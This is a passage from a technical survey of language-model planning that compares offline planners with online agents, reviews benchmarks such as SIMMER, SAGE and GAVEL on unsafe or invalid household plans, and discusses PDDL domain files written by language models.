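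### Why acting need not be worse

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that for any offline planner, some online agent does at least as well. This agent first makes four calls to get the task overview, the objects, the rules and the current state, which together provide everything in the offline description. It then runs the offline planner on that information, carries out the plan one action at a time, and declares the goal reached.

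The simulator starts in the same state and applies the same rules as the offline check. If the plan is valid, the agent can carry out every action in order, and the last one reaches the goal. If the planner correctly answers that the task is impossible, the agent submits that answer. A wrong answer from the planner scores zero offline, so the agent cannot do worse.

The agent needs one call for each action plus five more. For solvable tasks, the limit is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater. Every successful offline plan in the experiment would have fitted within this limit.

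This argument still holds when errors are fatal, because an impossible action also invalidates an offline plan. The rule removes one advantage of acting online, the chance to try something else after a mistake, but it does not put the online agent at a disadvantage to the offline planner. If an agent does worse than an offline planner using the same model, the cause must be how the agent's design presents the task, what the agent looks up, or when it commits to an action, though the proof does not show which.

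### Results in the two settings

The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. The first six methods are offline prompting strategies, and the last three are online agent designs.

| Method | How it works | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Writes the plan in one call | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Chain of thought | Reasons freely, then writes the plan | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
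| Plan-and-Solve | Lists subgoals first | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| Step-Back | Lists constraints first | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Self-Refine | Corrects wrong names and formatting in its draft | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | Searches through partial plans | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| ReAct | Writes a thought before each call | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
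| Reflexion | ReAct with notes on its malformed calls | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Critic | ReAct with a reviewer for each action | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

The best offline result was 77.5% and the best online result was 40.0%, both with GPT-4o. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the offline result is the best of six methods and the online result is the best of three. With the simplest method in each setting, the four models together solved 56 of 160 tasks offline and 37 online, and each model did worse online.

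The gap appeared in every domain. These figures combine all models and methods:

| Domain | Actions in the shortest plans | Solved offline | Solved online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–14 | 30.2% | 7.3% |
| Gripper | 5–29 | 46.4% | 37.5% |
| Logistics | 9–63 | 30.2% | 14.6% |
| LoadBalancing | 3–8 | 55.7% | 34.4% |
| Hospital | 2–11 | 27.6% | 11.5% |

Longer plans were not necessarily harder. Gripper plans repeat a simple pattern, whereas a short Blocksworld plan may involve goals that interfere with each other.

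Precondition violations caused most failures in both settings. An impossible action appeared in 89% of failed offline plans and ended 84% of failed online episodes. The Critic design was supposed to prevent such actions, but its reviewer is the same model as the agent, has only the information the agent already has, and cannot query the state. Violations ended 66% of Critic episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct. Each rejected proposal also used up a call, so 15% of Critic episodes ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

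The experiment is too small to rank the prompting strategies, because each method had only one run on 40 solvable tasks. With GPT-4o, chain of thought solved nine tasks that direct prompting failed, and failed one that direct prompting solved. That difference would be significant as a single test (p = 0.02), but the researchers made 20 such comparisons offline, and some may look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none of the gains remained significant. A difference had to be at least 25 points offline, or 22.5 online, to remain significant, so the test would not detect a real improvement of 10 or 15 points.

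The gap between the best offline result and the best online result is clearer. Their 95% intervals are 65% to 90% and 25% to 55%, respectively, although these cover only variation between tasks, not between repeated runs.

### What rare inspection explains

Online agents queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries, although the instruction included advice to check the state when unsure.

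A low rate can be sensible because these worlds change only when the agent acts. An agent could query the state once, work out a complete plan, and carry it out without checking again. At 5.8 actions per episode, that would give a rate of about 17%. In its successful LoadBalancing episode, GPT-4o made one query for four actions, a rate of 25%. However, the agent never queried the state in 58% of the episodes with at least one action, which is more worrying.

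The agents did not benefit from being online because they rarely inspected the state, and so seldom used the chance to correct mistaken beliefs about it. This does not explain why they did worse than the offline planners, which cannot query the state at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest overconfident commitment as the more likely cause. An offline planner writes the whole plan before anyone carries out a step, whereas these agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan, based on beliefs they rarely check.

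That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The offline description includes the whole initial situation, while an online agent that never queries the state has only a summary and whatever it looks up about individual objects. The summary in the LoadBalancing example omits little, but if others omit more, skipping the first query could cause part of the drop. Giving online agents the full offline description at the start would help separate the two explanations.

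### Recognising unsolvable tasks

The unsolvable tasks are small modifications of solvable ones. In Logistics, for example, the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city, and in Blocksworld they asked for a ring of blocks. The models correctly declared a task unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%): 22 of 240 offline and 10 of 120 online. Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from a single Gripper task in which the robot can never pick up a ball. The models wrongly declared a task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

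Ending the run at the first invalid action may have lowered the online figure. About nine in ten of the unrecognised cases online ended this way, so the agent had no chance to reconsider. If agents had received error messages instead, some might have concluded that no plan existed, but others might have given up on solvable tasks, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with PyPDDLEngine.

Among reasoning models, o1-preview recognised only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems in 2024, but newer ones do much better on some puzzles. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) tested three of them on the 8-puzzle and on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver matches people to houses and other attributes using clues:

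| Model | 8-puzzle, solvable | 8-puzzle, unsolvable | Zebra, solvable | Zebra, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.2% | 79.0% | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 43.6% | 97.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 28.9% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 91.0% |

A model that labelled every puzzle unsolvable would score 100% on the unsolvable puzzles and zero on the solvable ones. All three models failed most of the solvable 8-puzzles, so their 8-puzzle results are weak evidence that they can tell the two kinds apart. A simple counting rule also identifies unsolvable 8-puzzles without any planning. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on the Zebra puzzles are stronger evidence because they are above 90% for both kinds.

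### Whether agents recover when errors are not fatal

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend having a validator block impossible actions before execution, instead of letting the model decide whether to check. In their benchmark, this would turn every precondition violation into an error message, but they leave open whether agents would then recover.

With ReAct, GPT-4o solved 16 of the 40 tasks, and precondition violations ended another 19 attempts. If it could recover from those violations, it would have to complete seven of the 19 to match direct prompting offline, and 15 to match chain of thought.

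The closest evidence comes from *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, by Stein, Fišer and colleagues, which used the same version of GPT-4o. In their step-by-step setting, an impossible action left the state unchanged, and the model received the reason, for example that a truck was not at the location it was supposed to leave. The table compares GPT-4o's results in the two studies:

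| Method | Errors fatal, 40 tasks | Errors explained, 260 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 57.5% | 38% |
| Whole plan with reasoning | 77.5% | 48% |
| One action at a time | not tested | 67% |
| One action at a time with reasoning | 40.0% | 75% |

When errors were not fatal, acting step by step beat planning ahead by a wide margin. The ability to recover from errors probably contributed, but the studies also differed in their tasks and prompts. Stein and colleagues put the full task description and a solved example in the prompt, whereas the agents in the other study had no example and had to look up the task themselves. A model that plans ahead also gets no error messages unless it can try again. In the PyPDDLEngine experiment, where the whole-plan method could retry, acting step by step had no clear advantage.

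Explaining errors did not always help. When Stein and colleagues replaced the names in Blocksworld with generic ones such as "action1" and "predicate3", GPT-4o without reasoning solved nothing, whether it wrote whole plans or acted one step at a time. On older competition problems, the step-by-step method with reasoning solved 179 of 675, compared with 66 for whole plans with reasoning. Most of those 179 came from a few domains where the method worked fairly well, and it solved little or nothing in most others.

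When the agent in *ReCAP* (2025) proposes an invalid action, its next prompt includes diagnostic hints and an instruction to repair the remaining subtasks. The agent succeeded 70% of the time on cooking tasks from the Robotouille benchmark, compared with 38% for ReAct. On tasks where the agent can do other work while it waits for something to finish, the figures were 53% and 24%. ReCAP also changes how the agent keeps track of its overall plan, so the repair prompts may account for only part of the gain.

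Newer models can recover from at least one kind of error. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on tasks with missing information. In one domain, the agent knows which room contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only as far as the connections it has seen, while a bold one guesses the rest and plans all the way to the coin. If the agent tries an impossible move, it stays where it is, receives an error message and plans again.

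Both approaches succeeded about equally often, but the bold planners made many more failed attempts. With accurate statistics about the layout, bold planners needed about 40% fewer model calls than cautious ones. Under a fatal rule, the first wrong guess would have ended the episode, so Huang and colleagues recommend caution where failures are serious or irreversible, as in a laboratory protocol. However, the bold planners' errors came mainly from not knowing the map. Recovering from them is different from recovering after overlooking a known precondition, which was the usual failure in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study.

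Newer models also differ in how often they gather information before acting. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), five models could scan or measure their surroundings as well as move. They generally gathered information early in an episode, and GPT-5 mini did this much more than some of the others. The 7.3% inspection rate may therefore not apply to recent models.

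Optional checking still has limits with recent models. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let models try actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting for real. The four tasks were visual and included Sokoban and robot manipulation. GPT-5 used the copy at least once in 21% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 61%. GPT-5's average success rate was 47% without the copy and 48% with it. Its largest gain, from 77% to 89%, was in FrozenLake, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole.

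When Qian and colleagues instructed models to simulate before every action, average success fell in all four tasks. Even when simulation was optional, models often misread the results or kept replanning without making progress. A validator that intercepts only impossible actions would give the model less to interpret, because it would return output only when it rejected an action. The model would still have to find a better action after each rejection.

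## SIMMER: kitchen plans that pass every precondition and still fail

A validator that only blocks impossible actions cannot catch a plan whose actions are all possible but whose result is unsafe. Such plans rarely arise in the blocks world, where only the blocks' final positions matter, but they arise easily in a kitchen. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, June 2026) uses a symbolic world model of a kitchen to detect them.

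The world model has 77 actions and 262 objects, taken from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 extracted them and drafted most of their definitions, and the researchers corrected its work by hand. As in PDDL, each action has preconditions and effects. There are 100 tasks, each to prepare one dish, and they involve 26.6 actions on average. For each task, the language model writes a complete plan that ends with serving the dish.

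### The contaminated salad

In the main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then uses the unwashed board for salad vegetables. The table gives a simplified version that ignores the knife:

| Action | Preconditions | Contaminated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slice the raw chicken on the board | All hold | Board |
| Cook the chicken | All hold | Board |
| Slice the lettuce on the board | All hold | Board, lettuce |
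| Serve the salad | All hold | Board, lettuce |

A program that checked only preconditions would accept this plan. Washing the board before the third action would make the salad safe, and so would slicing the lettuce first, but no precondition requires either.

SIMMER's executor, the program that runs the plans, goes through the actions in order, checking preconditions and updating the state. The state includes contamination, which spreads from raw meat or unwashed vegetables to any surface they touch, and from there to the next food. After the last action, the executor checks the state for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

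Lu and colleagues call a precondition violation an immediate failure. They use "latent failure", a term from safety engineering, for a mistake that violates no precondition and causes no error message when it happens. A latent failure is irreversible if no later action can correct it. Forgetting to salt the soup is latent but reversible. The contaminated lettuce counts as irreversible, although the executor reports contamination only if the robot serves the food without cooking it afterwards. The same mistake with soup vegetables could therefore be harmless.

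The salad plan is valid if the goal is only to serve a salad. If the goal also requires uncontaminated lettuce, the plan is still executable but not valid, and an ordinary validator with contamination in its domain would reject it. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended PDDL with constraints on a plan as a whole, which could forbid unsafe states along the way as well as at the end. So symbolic models can represent latent failures, as SIMMER's does, but checking preconditions alone will not find them.

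In SIMMER's published pseudocode, the executor lets an action change the state even if its preconditions don't hold, whereas VAL stops at the first failure. A single plan can therefore have several immediate failures, and the later ones may occur in a state that the plan could never have reached. The audit also doesn't compare the dish with the recipe, so nothing in the pseudocode would detect forgotten baking powder, which Lu and colleagues give as an example of a latent failure. "Error-free" therefore means only that the executor found no fault, which is a weaker standard than validity.

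### Results for three frontier models

Lu and colleagues ran the tests in March 2026. The first four columns give the number of plans out of 100, and the last two give averages per plan:

| Model | Error-free | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 1.75 | 1.11 |
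| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 1.97 | 0.50 |

Three open-weight models wrote two error-free plans in 300 attempts. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking, so their scores may understate what they can do.

Many plans had both kinds of failure. By subtraction, 13 plans from GPT-5.4, 17 from Gemini 3 Flash and 4 from Claude Opus 4.6 passed every precondition check and still failed. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, that is half of the plans without an immediate failure.

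Immediate failures most often involved what the robot was holding. It can hold only one object, but models had it grab an egg while it was holding a bowl, or slice a lemon without first picking up a knife. Other steps did not fit the current state of the kitchen, such as opening a refrigerator that was already open or pouring from an empty container. A few plans included chopping a liquid or using objects that did not exist.

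Most latent failures came from contamination that spread by contact. Others came from omitting steps that recipes leave unstated, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it, or from leaving appliances on once the dish was ready. Of the latent failures, 97% were irreversible for Claude Opus 4.6, but slightly under half were for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, so Lu and colleagues' statement that the majority are irreversible does not hold for those two models.

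### Which rules the models were told

SIMMER's basic prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, lists the properties, state and location of every object and the preconditions and effects of every action. It also includes reminders that the robot can hold only one object, that it must open a container before taking anything out, and that all preconditions must hold. Most immediate failures therefore broke rules stated in the prompt.

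The prompt has no instruction about food safety or switching appliances off. The sample of action definitions in the appendix doesn't mention contamination either. For example, the only listed effects of putting an object on a surface are that the object is on the surface and the hand is empty. A model could still infer the danger from general knowledge, since the chicken is labelled as raw protein. Some unstated rules are easier to guess than others, because nearly everyone would expect a cook to turn off the stove, but many people never wash an egg.

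Other evidence suggests that models often have this kind of knowledge and fail to act on it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) placed hazards, such as a phone in a sink, in simulated kitchens. Models were asked to identify the hazard in one test and to deal with it during a household task in another. Given a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. For unsanitary conditions, the figures were 92.9% and 28.6%. Gemini was tested on only 100 examples across six kinds of hazard, so the figures for any one kind are rough.

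### Feedback after every action

Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 feedback from the executor after each action. They did this with ReAct, which appeared in the previous section, and with Inner Monologue, which adds the result of each action to the prompt as text.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent | Irreversible | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, no feedback | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
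| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |

Feedback nearly eliminated immediate failures. The older agents in the previous section had no chance to recover from impossible actions, but when the executor reported each one to GPT-5.4, the model could evidently avoid or correct almost all of them. But the share of error-free plans barely changed, because latent failures rose by nearly 80%.

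Feedback did not reduce latent failures because the executor reports an error only when an action is impossible. If the robot slices lettuce on a contaminated board, the executor gives the same reply as it would for a clean one, so nothing in the feedback prompts the model to change its plan.

Lu and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra actions that the model takes when it replans, each of which is another opportunity for something to go wrong. Suppose the robot is holding raw chicken and tries to pick up a knife. The executor rejects the action because the hand is full, which is the most common immediate failure. The model makes the obvious correction by putting the chicken on the counter, then picks up the knife. The chicken has now contaminated the counter, which is a latent failure.

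This explanation is plausible but untested. Comparing how many actions the plans contained and which actions caused the contamination would help test it. The instructions may also have differed, since the paper prints its other main prompts but not the one for ReAct. But the two interactive methods produced similar increases, so a quirk of one prompt is a less likely cause.

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (October 2026) also tried ReAct in preliminary experiments for *CAPSafe*, a test of household safety, and found no significant improvement. They suggest that feedback adds little when the model already has a full description of the scene.

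One remedy would be to turn hazards into preconditions. If slicing required a clean board, the executor would reject the third action in the salad plan, and ReAct would probably correct it. Serving could likewise require every appliance to be off. But always requiring a clean board would also rule out harmless plans, such as slicing vegetables on the chicken's board and then cooking everything together. Whether the board matters depends on what the robot does later, which a precondition cannot check.

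The list of preconditions would also never be complete. AI pioneer John McCarthy illustrated this with a person crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can think of more conditions. Researchers call this the qualification problem. The spread of contamination is an example of the related ramification problem, which concerns an action's indirect effects. If a designer leaves out a precondition or an indirect effect, the program gives no warning, because it cannot distinguish a plan that violates the missing rule from a correct one.

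### Predicting each change before acting

The most successful method in SIMMER, which Lu and colleagues call counterfactual foresight simulation, used no feedback from the executor. Before committing to each action, the model must work out what the robot is holding, whether the preconditions are met, what the action will change and whether it creates a food hazard. It must also consider whether everything will be in a safe state at the end. If any check fails, the model revises the action.

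With this prompt, GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%, at about a twenty-fifth of the cost of ReAct. In one task, its original plan had the robot handle raw bacon at step 14, pick up bread with unwashed hands at step 46, and leave the stove on. With the new prompt, the plan had the robot handle the bread and parmesan before touching the bacon and switch off the stove before serving.

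The prompt does more than ask for predictions, however. It names several of the hazards that the basic prompt omits, including the use of one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables. An ablation separates the two parts:

| GPT-5.4's failures per plan | Basic prompt | With state tracking | With safety checks | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
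| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

State tracking cut immediate failures by 61% but left latent ones unchanged. A model that tracks only the effects it has been given will miss contamination, because contamination is not among them. ReAct had the same problem, even though it got its state information from the executor. Safety checks halved the latent failures, and adding state tracking reduced them further. To prevent contamination, a model needs to know both that raw chicken contaminates a board and which board the chicken was on.

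Results for self-refinement, in which the model reviews its own draft once, support the same conclusion. The review prompt includes a checklist that covers washing hands and turning off heat sources. Self-refinement reduced latent failures to 0.40 per plan for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for foresight. So a list of hazards seems to account for most of the improvement in latent failures, just as detailed instructions made most of the difference to self-criticism in Blocksworld. Foresight, which checks each step in advance, did better on immediate failures. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.47 of these with foresight and 1.22 with self-refinement.

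The size of the overall gain is uncertain for another reason. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort with the foresight prompt and at low effort with the basic one, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking only with foresight. The other four models kept the same settings, so their results are better evidence about the prompt itself:

| Model | Error-free, basic prompt | Error-free, foresight | Settings |
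|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 54 | More reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 52 | More reasoning |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 26 | Unchanged |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 24 | Unchanged |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |

DeepSeek V3.2's improvement shows that the prompt can help a great deal without extra reasoning, but the prompt does not help every model. The paper's significance test lists a reduction of 0.58 latent failures per plan for GPT-5.4, which is inconsistent with the 0.77 implied by the main table.

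CAPSafe tests the effect of stating the rules more cleanly. Its simulator runs plans for 243 household tasks with an average of 12 potential hazards each, and checks for hazards before every action and at the end. Gemini 3 Pro completed about 93% of the tasks with or without safety guidelines, but the share it completed safely rose from 35.8% without them to 67.5% with them. It rose to 78.2% when Farag and colleagues added examples of safe plans and had the model review its own plan.

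Stating the rules helped weaker models much less. Guidelines raised Qwen2.5-72B's safe completion rate only from 16.1% to 18.5%, while examples of safe plans raised it to 39.5%. Qwen3-32B judged the safety of single actions correctly 92.6% of the time, the best result of the nine models, but completed at most 31% of the tasks safely. Judging one action when asked is evidently easier than applying the same knowledge throughout a long plan.

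### SAGE: hand-written rules that block impossible actions

Two systems from September 2026 check household plans before execution. One of them, *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), uses a checker made of about 250 lines of hand-written Python. The checker tracks the robot's location, which objects it has found, what it is holding, and which things are open or switched on. A typical rule is that the robot can pick up an object only if it has found the object and its hand is empty.

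The language model divides a task into two to five subgoals and writes actions for each. If the checker finds a violation, it gives the model the reason, and the model rewrites the actions for that subgoal. If an action fails during execution, the model replaces only the rest of the failed subgoal and keeps the later subgoals. In tests with one deliberately caused failure per task, all the methods recovered every time, but this one used an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrite the whole remaining plan.

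Bui and colleagues also added the checker to other planners and ran them in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. Across four models on 38 tasks, the checker blocked 206 impossible actions. The share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already divided the task or reasoned step by step.

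On a separate benchmark, VirtualHome, the checker shortened plans and helped the smaller models write more executable ones, but the plans were no more likely to achieve the goal. In AI2-THOR, two people judged 72 outcomes without being told which method had produced them. They rated 53% of SAGE's attempts successful, compared with 40% for plans written in a single call. The sample is small, and one judge was on the research team.

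The models ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and SAGE's advantage may not carry over to stronger models. On VirtualHome, the checker slightly reduced the share of a 14-billion-parameter model's plans that were executable. SAGE's plans also often named objects that were not on the list of visible objects. With Qwen 2.5 7B, this happened in 53% of steps on the harder tasks.

Bui and colleagues call the checker a safety monitor, but it checks only whether the robot can perform an action. It would let the robot slice lettuce on the contaminated board or leave the stove on after cooking.

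### GAVEL: a graph that repairs plans

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of rooms, objects and the relations between them, such as "inside" and "on top". The graph also records whether objects are open, switched on, cooked, washed or dried. The program runs a proposed plan on the graph and checks preconditions, the goal and two safety rules, which require the robot to close any container it has opened and switch off certain appliances. It therefore detects a stove left on, one of SIMMER's latent failures. The graph doesn't record contamination, so the program would still accept the salad.

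GAVEL repairs many errors without asking the language model. If the robot tries to grasp a cup that is too far away, the violated precondition determines the correction, so GAVEL inserts a step that takes the robot to the cup. It can also add a step to open a closed container or switch off an appliance. It asks the language model for a new plan only when the graph does not determine a repair, and it allows at most five model calls.

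Wang and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones on 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities. The reference plans average 12.2 actions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Calls | Qwen3-8B | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.8% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 |
| Errors returned to the model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Repair by the graph only | 67.7% | 1 | 76.2% | 1 |
| GAVEL, with both | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

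For the smaller model, automatic repair worked better than asking the model to correct its own errors, and for the larger model it worked equally well with fewer calls. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

GAVEL also helped stronger models. On 100 instructions that each combined two to five tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol took no longer to plan with GAVEL than without it, so the graph must have repaired nearly all of the model's errors without another model call.

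On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about the same as Qwen3-8B, which is surprising for a much stronger model. This may be because the prompt omitted some of the rules. Wang and colleagues' list of what the model receives includes the action definitions and the goals, but not the rules about closing containers and switching off appliances. If the scoring enforced those rules, part of GAVEL's gain came from supplying them.

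GAVEL with Qwen3-8B failed 38 of the 500 combined instructions. Only five of those plans could not be executed, and nine missed part of the goal. In 21 cases, the error occurred before planning, when a small language model extracted the relevant objects from the instruction. The graph then lacked an object or contained the wrong one, and checking the plan against it could not correct the mistake.

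## Symbolic models written by the language model

GAVEL's graph sometimes contained the wrong objects, but people wrote its rules, as they did for most of the systems described so far. A household robot with a new set of tools has no PDDL file, and writing one takes an expert. A language model can instead write the file from an English description. The planner and the validator then depend on that file for all their information about the world.

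### Two systems from 2023

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a human expert wrote the domain file, which contains the rules, and GPT-4 had the easier job of turning the English description of each task into a problem file. The prompt contained one example of a description with its problem file. Fast Downward then found a plan, and GPT-4 translated it into English.

The table gives the share of 20 tasks per domain for which each method produced a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

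| Domain | Task | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Mix cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers | Carry objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storage | Move crates with hoists | 25% | 85% |
| Termes | Build structures by carrying and climbing blocks | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld | Replace flat tyres | 15% | 90% |

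Without the example in the prompt, LLM+P solved nothing. In one problem file that GPT-4 wrote without the example, it called the empty hand "empty", a name the domain did not define, and left out the fact that the bottom block, b1, was on the table. The undefined name made the file invalid. Correcting the name would have made the file valid, but the problem would still have had no solution, because the goal was to put b1 on b2 and the arm can lift a block only from the table or from another block. Liu and colleagues attribute most of LLM+P's failures to faulty problem files of this kind. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left tiles disconnected, so the robots could not reach them.

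Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, also had GPT-4 write the rules, one action at a time. GPT-4 kept a growing list of the facts it had defined so that later actions could reuse them. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because a fact defined for one action, such as the fact that furniture can be closed in the rule for opening furniture, may matter to an earlier one.

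Graduate students who knew PDDL examined the rules GPT-4 had written for 41 actions in three domains and found 59 errors, 53 of them in a household domain with 22 actions. Three of the 59 were syntax errors, and most of the rest were missing or wrong preconditions and effects. For example, the rule for picking up an object from a piece of furniture omitted the condition that nothing else be on top of the object, although GPT-4 had already defined the predicate needed to express it. GPT-3.5 made more than 350 errors.

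GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors in its rules after receiving 59 comments in plain English, such as a note that an item can no longer be picked up after mashing. With the corrected rules, the planner Fast Downward solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the Logistics tasks. GPT-4 alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. When the plan validator VAL used the same rules to check GPT-4's plans and return errors, GPT-4 solved 48% of the household tasks and 33% of the Logistics tasks. In 2023, then, a planner made better use of a good symbolic model than a language model did.

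The planner also occasionally produced odd actions that no rule forbade, such as putting a knife on a toaster. GPT-4's own plans rarely included actions this odd.

### An error that no one notices

If a problem file lacks a necessary fact, the planner finds no plan, so the user knows that something is wrong. A rule that permits too much is harder to notice because the planner can still find a plan.

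Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models*, give an example from the blocks world. In the English description, the bottom block is no longer clear after stacking, but the language model wrote a rule that made it clear. The rule also omitted that the arm becomes empty. This omission would soon expose the problem, since the arm could never pick up another block.

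Suppose the four actions are correct except that the stack rule lacks one delete effect, so the lower block still counts as clear after a block is placed on it. Blocks A, B and C are on the table, and a user asks for A and B to go on C. The language model translates this literally into the goal of having A on C and B on C.

| Step | Action | Check under the faulty rules | On a real table |
|---|---|---|---|
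| 1 | Pick up A | Passes | Possible |
| 2 | Stack A on C | Passes, and C remains clear | Possible, but A now covers C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Passes | Possible |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Passes, because C is still listed as clear | Impossible, because A is in the way |

With the correct rules, a planner would prove that no plan exists, and the user could explain that they wanted a tower. With the faulty rules, the planner returns these four actions. VAL accepts them because it checks them against the same faulty rules, under which every precondition and both goal facts are true.

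The error can also lead to an invalid plan for a reasonable request. In the three-block example from the first section, C is on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The faulty rules allow this plan: pick up B, stack it on C, unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack it on B. At the third step, the arm lifts C with B still on top. The plan has six actions, as many as the shortest correct plan, so even a planner that guarantees shortest plans might return it.

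A validator with the correct rules would reject that third step, but if someone already had those rules, the language model would not need to write them.

### Files that parse, files with a plan, and files that match the world

A generated file can therefore succeed in a weaker or a stronger sense. It parses if a program can read it as PDDL. It is solvable if a planner can use it to find a plan. It matches the intended world if it allows the same actions, with the same results. The faulty stack rule parses and yields plans, but it does not match a world where each block has room for only one other block directly on top.

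In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu measured part of this gap with nine models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on about 100 domains. The models received descriptions of every action and every kind of fact. When they wrote one action at a time and had up to three rounds of syntax corrections, about 93% of their domain files parsed. But the preconditions scored only about 64 out of 100 for agreement with a reference file, and the effects about 70, where 100 means exactly the same conditions as the reference.

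These scores appear to count an unreadable file as zero. If so, the averages among the files that parsed would be roughly 69 and 75. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since two files can express the same rule differently. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that preconditions score lower because descriptions usually state what an action does but leave some of its requirements implicit.

### More computation while writing the rules

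Yu and colleagues improved generated domain files without further training the model. Their method samples several candidate files and keeps those the model assigned the highest probability. The model then criticises and rewrites each one over several rounds. With eight candidates and five rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote acceptable files for 85.2% of 283 competition domains, compared with 21.9% in a single attempt. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote acceptable files for 55.8% in a single attempt.

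"Acceptable" here means that the file passed VAL's checks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that VAL cannot detect rules that contradict the intended world. A more demanding test used the files to solve planning tasks. The table compares them with direct planning by o1-preview, which had one attempt or eight:

| Domain | o1-preview, one attempt | o1-preview, any of eight | Best of 16 files | Best of 16 files, then revised |
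|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Barman | 13% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Tyreworld | 33% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Grippers | 38% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Termes | 0% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 5% | 33% | 0% | 81% |

Sampling alone was enough in five domains but failed completely in Blocksworld, where revision was needed. Scores tend to be either very high or very low because all tasks in a domain share one domain file, so a single wrong rule can make every task fail.

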